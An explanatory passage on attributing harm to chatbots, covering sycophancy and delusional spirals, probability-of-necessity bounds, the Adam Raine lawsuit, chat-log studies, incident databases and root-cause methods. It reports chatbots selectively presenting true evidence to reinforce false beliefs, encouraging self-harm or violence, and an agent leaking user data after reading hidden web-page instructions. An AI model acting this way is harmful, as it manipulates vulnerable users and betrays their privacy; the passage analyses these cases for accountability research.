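Chandra and colleagues first tried stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence. It can still choose which true evidence to report, and at least one of the two pieces supports the false claim 64% of the time. The threshold for a fully convinced user therefore rises from 1/6 to about 42%, which only partly solves the problem. They also tried telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that users would try to judge how far to trust it. This greatly reduced spiralling, but the rate stayed above that of an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5.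 At higher levels, users noticed the flattery and discounted it. With both remedies in place, some users still spiralled, because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

The model shows that sycophancy would be enough to produce delusional spirals in people who reason this way. It can't show that sycophancy caused any real case, because the researchers assumed in building it that the chatbot's messages affect the user's beliefs. They argue that real people could resist no better than ideal reasoners. That seems too strong, because the model's user has no other source of information and never closes the chat, while a real person can ask a friend or not take the chatbot very seriously.

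Records of real delusional conversations only partly match the model. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users in 15.3% of theirs. These chatbots may have added to delusions as well as agreed with them, although longer messages also leave more room for an endorsement. If the same model versions are still available, researchers could sample alternative replies to the stored prompts and test whether people wrote more delusional messages after the chatbot happened to give the more grandiose of two possible replies.

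## Attributing harm in a single incident

Lawyers who handle drug and chemical cases distinguish general causation, whether a type of product can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so for a particular person. Randomized trials and population studies mostly address the general question. Even if chatbots can cause delusions, a particular user's delusion may have another cause. Conversely, a chatbot could contribute to one person's death without changing its users' average mood enough for any survey to detect.

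### The probability of necessity

Specific causation concerns the probability of necessity (PN) introduced earlier, the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure. Let x be heavy use, x′ its absence, y distress and y′ no distress. Then

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid X = x,\ Y = y)$$

where $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome the person would have had without heavy use. Nobody can observe that outcome for a heavy user, but Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 that data can still limit the possible values of PN:

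$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(y) - P(y \mid do(x'))}{P(x, y)}\right) \le \mathrm{PN} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(y' \mid do(x')) - P(x', y')}{P(x, y)}\right)$$

The survey of 1,000 users supplies most of these terms. Of those users, 18% are distressed, and 6% are both distressed and heavy users. The survey can't supply P(y | do(x′)), the distress rate if heavy use ended, which has to come from an experiment or a causal graph.

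Counting people shows why the bounds hold. Of 200 heavy users, 60 are distressed. If use causes distress and nothing confounds the two, ending heavy use would leave 15% of the 200, or 30 people, distressed. At least 30 of the 60 must therefore owe their distress to heavy use, so PN is at least 0.5. But PN could be as high as 1, because heavy use might have caused all 60 cases while protecting 30 of the other 140 users. Ending heavy use would then relieve all 60 but cause distress in those 30, so the total would still be 30. If we assume that heavy use never protects anyone, PN is exactly 0.5.

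Other explanations of the same survey give lower minimums:

| Explanation of 30% against 15% | Distress if heavy use ended | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes distress | 15% | 0.5 |
| Loneliness causes both, and use adds 10 points | 16% | 0.33 |
| Loneliness causes both, and use adds nothing | 18% | 0 |
| Distress causes use | 18% | 0 |

In the last two rows, the formula's upper bound is still 1, because the rate could stay at 18% if heavy use harmed some people and protected an equal number of others. But if the graph has no arrow from use to distress, heavy use harmed nobody and PN is 0.

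PN also depends on which people the analyst compares. Suppose heavy use raises the rate of distress from 50% to 60% among people with a history of depression, and from 5% to 20% among everyone else. If there is no confounding, PN for a distressed heavy user is at least 1/6 if the person has a history of depression and at least 3/4 if not. Both sides in a lawsuit therefore have good reason to argue about the person's past.

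### "More likely than not"

In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. If there is no confounding and the exposure never protects anyone, the probability of necessity (PN) equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, so it exceeds 50% only if the exposure more than doubles the risk. Some American courts have used a doubled risk as a threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. Rates of 30% with the exposure and 15% without it would give a PN of exactly 50%, just short of the standard. But a risk ratio below two doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on PN if the exposure may protect some people.

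Courts also look at evidence about the individual. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

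The point about his earlier suicidal thoughts appeals to reverse causation or a confounder. It is a fairly strong reply to the claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal, but a weaker reply to the claim that ChatGPT made him more likely to act on thoughts he already had. The probability of necessity can be high for the death even if it is low for the thoughts.

The answer also depends on which alternative we compare with what happened. Without ChatGPT, he might have searched the web or talked to a friend. With a safer version of ChatGPT, he might have had the same conversations until the chatbot ended them or alerted someone. A claim of defective design relies on the second comparison. Replaying his messages on a safer model could show how that model would have answered, but not what he would have done next.

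### What the logs of 19 users show

Lawyers and researchers can sometimes obtain complete chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers wrote 28 codes for things users and chatbots say, and used a language model to apply them to every message. In a test on 560 messages, most human raters agreed with only 61% of the codes the model had assigned, so percentages based on its coding are rough.

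The logs are most informative about what the chatbots did. The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%.

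Some sequences suggest that chatbots followed their users' lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who wanted a long conversation may have been more likely to turn to romance.

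*The Dynamics of Delusion* used the same people's logs to compare influence in both directions. In its model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that later messages will do so, and this effect fades with each turn.

| Influence | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
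| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users' effect on chatbots was stronger but briefer than chatbots' effect on users. The chatbot's effect became the larger one after two or three turns, but by then each raised the odds of a delusional message by only about a fifth. On average, the largest influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. These results suggest that users tend to start an escalation, which chatbots then tend to sustain.

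The chatbot's effect on its own later messages is the most credible finding, because a chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, and editing one bad reply in simulated conversations made the later ones slightly safer. The effect on users is less certain. When a user brings up telepathy, both sides will probably write more delusional messages for a while. The chatbot's messages will then predict the user's later ones, even if the user would have written much the same in a diary. The labels could strengthen this correlation, because the labelling model read the three preceding messages for context, so a delusional claim from the chatbot may have led it to label the user's next ambiguous message delusional too. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is vulnerable to unobserved confounding.

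Individual logs can show where an idea came from. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained physics incorrectly. Another gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. The chatbot seems to have contributed more to the content of the first delusion than to that of the second. But someone prone to delusions might have developed a different one without a chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that radio and television have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

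### Choosing cases by their outcome

All 19 people used a chatbot, and all showed signs of delusion because the researchers excluded logs without such signs. The bounds on PN require the rate of delusion among comparable users and an estimate of what that rate would be without the chatbot, and these logs provide neither. The logs also can't show which chatbot behaviours are unusual in such cases. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages to these users, but they may be about as sycophantic in long conversations that end harmlessly.

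The way people entered the study also makes it harder to tell who escalates. Many came from a support group for people who felt that AI had harmed them. Someone whose chatbot seemed to lead them into a delusion has much more reason to join such a group than someone who used a chatbot to write down a delusion they already had, so the sample probably overrepresents cases in which the chatbot played a large part.

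A better study would collect logs from people who used the same chatbots for similar lengths of time, including people who weren't harmed. If researchers only have logs from people who were harmed, they could compare the weeks before each person's crisis with earlier weeks. This comparison still wouldn't rule out reverse causation, since someone whose health is getting worse will write different messages and receive different replies.

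### When users name the cause

Users sometimes say that a chatbot changed what they believed or did. Sharma and colleagues used such statements in their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They counted someone's beliefs, values or actions as distorted only if the conversation contained explicit evidence of this.

For value judgments, the researchers' instructions to the labelling model included a "causal link requirement". A case counted only if the user had adopted a moral view from the chatbot, later regretted it, and connected that regret to something the chatbot said or did. "You made me think X was okay, but it's not who I am" would qualify. Regretting an action without mentioning the AI's influence would not, nor would crediting a therapist with the change of heart. If the link was unclear, the model had to answer "unknown" or "no". The researchers found no qualifying cases.

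The rule for false beliefs was looser. A conversation could count if the user said that they had acted on the belief or that the conversation had strengthened it. The researchers found this in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. One example in the instructions is a person who already believes that someone is watching them and thanks the chatbot for confirming it. That person might have been just as convinced a week later without the chatbot, so meeting this rule is weak evidence that the chatbot was necessary for the belief.

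These counts probably miss many real cases. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false, and most of those in the study still expressed the belief instead of regret. Others may have regretted taking the chatbot's advice but never returned to say so.

Users can also assign too much blame to a chatbot. Someone who says "I would never have sent that message without you" can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and may prefer to blame the chatbot for a decision that went badly. Their statement is more credible if the log supports part of it. If the chatbot wrote the message and the user reports sending it word for word, the chatbot clearly caused the wording. But the log can't show whether the relationship would have ended anyway.

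### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". Neither term requires that the system caused the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database's editors advise contributors to record a harm if someone could plausibly argue that it occurred. This rule is sensible for a public record, since waiting for proof would leave the database nearly empty, but an analyst can't treat each entry as a confirmed effect of AI.

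Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 associated media reports. Only 48 incidents had an official response, such as a statement from the developer. For most of the others, outsiders have only what journalists could find out. One classification scheme hosted by the database lists possible technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential". But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of the hosted schemes to the entire database.

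The number of entries in an incident database is also a poor guide to the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year, but a language model's estimate of the number of harms in them ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries that summarised large numbers of conversations or chatbots.

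Causal discovery on such data would be unsafe. Every entry involves both an AI system and an alleged harm, so neither varies, and no algorithm can learn from them whether one affects the other. An analyst could still look for links among the details, such as the developer and the severity of the harm, but the way incidents are reported can also create these links.

Suppose a famous developer and an obscure one each have 100 incidents, of which 20 are severe. Journalists report half of the famous developer's incidents, whatever their severity. They report half of the obscure developer's severe incidents but only 5% of its mild ones. The database then contains 10 severe and 40 mild incidents for the famous developer, and 10 severe and 4 mild ones for the obscure developer. Severe incidents make up 20% of the first group and 71% of the second, although the true share is 20% for both. With enough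 entries, the PC algorithm would link developer and severity, and more data collected this way would strengthen the evidence for this false link.

### Tracing a failure through the system

Investigators with access to a developer's records can work backward from the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, applies methods from fields such as aviation to agents, which are AI systems that act on their own through tools such as web browsers. It groups possible causes into three kinds:

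- **System factors** come from development and design, such as training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a malicious web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does.

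One incident can have several causes. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent that reads it sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer's checks on incoming text were too weak, the page was malicious, and the agent treated the page's text as a command. To test such explanations, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public incident databases rarely include any of these.

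Sometimes a cause is easy to identify. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, traced this to a change in the system prompt. The link is convincing because the behaviour was so specific. The cause was harder to identify when an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

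Fault-tree analysis makes such combinations explicit. An investigator puts the harm at the top of a diagram and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate means every cause below it had to be present, and an OR gate means any one would have been enough. For the data leak, the top gate might be an AND gate joining "the agent followed the malicious text" and "the agent had permission to send the data". Removing either cause would have prevented the leak.

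If two malicious pages would each have triggered the leak on their own (an OR gate), removing just one would have changed nothing, so the probability of necessity (PN) is zero for each page. It would be odd to conclude that neither page mattered, so PN is a poor measure of responsibility when there is more than one sufficient cause.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius in which language models inferred candidate causes for a fault tree from incident reports. This could save investigators time, but a model given only news coverage can't determine which safeguards failed inside a company, so the causes in its tree are hypotheses to check against the company's records.

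### What developers have to report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Under the safety chapter of its final version, from July 2025, a developer's report on a serious incident should include a root-cause analysis. The analysis should describe the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

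These requirements help developers find out why a model produced a dangerous answer. They give much less guidance on whether the answer changed what a person did, which the developer has to judge before it can say that an output "led to" a death. The Code doesn't prescribe a method such as fault trees or replay. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar complaint about its separate monitoring rules, which require developers to collect and analyse data but don't specify how.

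Deadlines limit what a first report can establish. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Act allows 10 days after a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Under the European Commission's template, the first report therefore covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive root causes. Reports under the OECD's framework include more detail from the start, including whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

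Among the open problems that Sidhu and colleagues listed in July 2026, several affect causal analysis directly:

- Regulators have not agreed whether reports should contain enough information to establish causes or only identify incidents that need investigation.
- It is unclear when an incident begins and ends, or whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many.
- Evidence may be spread across the developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the product, with nobody responsible for putting it together.
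- Detailed logs help investigators but expose users' private conversations.

Where an investigator sets the start and end of an incident matters a great deal for companion chatbots. If the incident starts with the first message about suicide, the investigator may never look at the months of conversation before it. But if it covers the whole relationship, thousands of messages become possible causes.

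### Lessons from software failures

Software engineers have tested automated root-cause analysis under much better conditions. Many online services consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another. If the payment service slows down, the checkout service waits for it, and soon the whole site is slow. Engineers then see dozens of abnormal measurements and must find the one where the trouble started.

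A discovery-based tool learns a causal graph from measurements such as response times and processor load, then follows the arrows backward from the visible problem to rank possible sources. Researchers can test it by deliberately causing a fault, such as overloading one service's processor, and checking how high the tool ranks that service. The service can rank high by chance, since a random ranking of 12 services puts the right one in the top five 42% of the time.

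In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (2024), Pham, Ha and Zhang evaluated the accuracy and speed of nine causal discovery methods and 21 root-cause methods. They found much room for improvement and warned that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance in real systems. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which includes a chapter based on the study, repeats the warning. After the 2024 study, the same researchers helped create RCAEval, a public benchmark of 735 failures from three microservice systems that lets others compare methods on the same faults.

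They also developed BARO, which detects when the measurements changed and ranks them by how far they moved from their normal range, without learning a causal graph. In their tests, it outperformed earlier methods, including several that learn graphs. Learning a graph seems to have added little here, as with the company data, where a plain correlation did at least as well as the discovery methods.

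AI incidents differ in how closely they resemble these failures:

| Condition | Microservice failure | Agent that leaks data | Months of companion use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense measurements | Frequent readings from every service | Every action, if the developer keeps logs | Every message, but rarely the user's state of mind |
| Known time of failure | Yes, when researchers inject the fault | Usually | Rarely, since distress may predate the first chat |
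| Repeatable test | Inject the fault again | Rerun the task in a copy of the environment | Replay produces new replies, but not the user's reactions |

Agent incidents come fairly close, so root-cause tools are more likely to be useful for them than for psychological harm. Developers could also test a tool the way microservice researchers do, by planting faults, such as malicious pages or faulty permissions, and checking whether the tool finds them.

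An investigator who can rerun an agent may not need a discovery method. Suppose the agent leaks the data in 90% of reruns with the suspicious page and in 30% of reruns without it. The investigator decides which reruns include the page, so nothing confounds the comparison. If the reruns match the original conditions, the probability that the page was necessary for the original leak is at least (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or two-thirds, which would meet the civil standard. In a case like Adam Raine's, nobody can rerun the person's last six months without the chatbot, so the rates have to come from other people. The two sides can then dispute how similar those people were to him.
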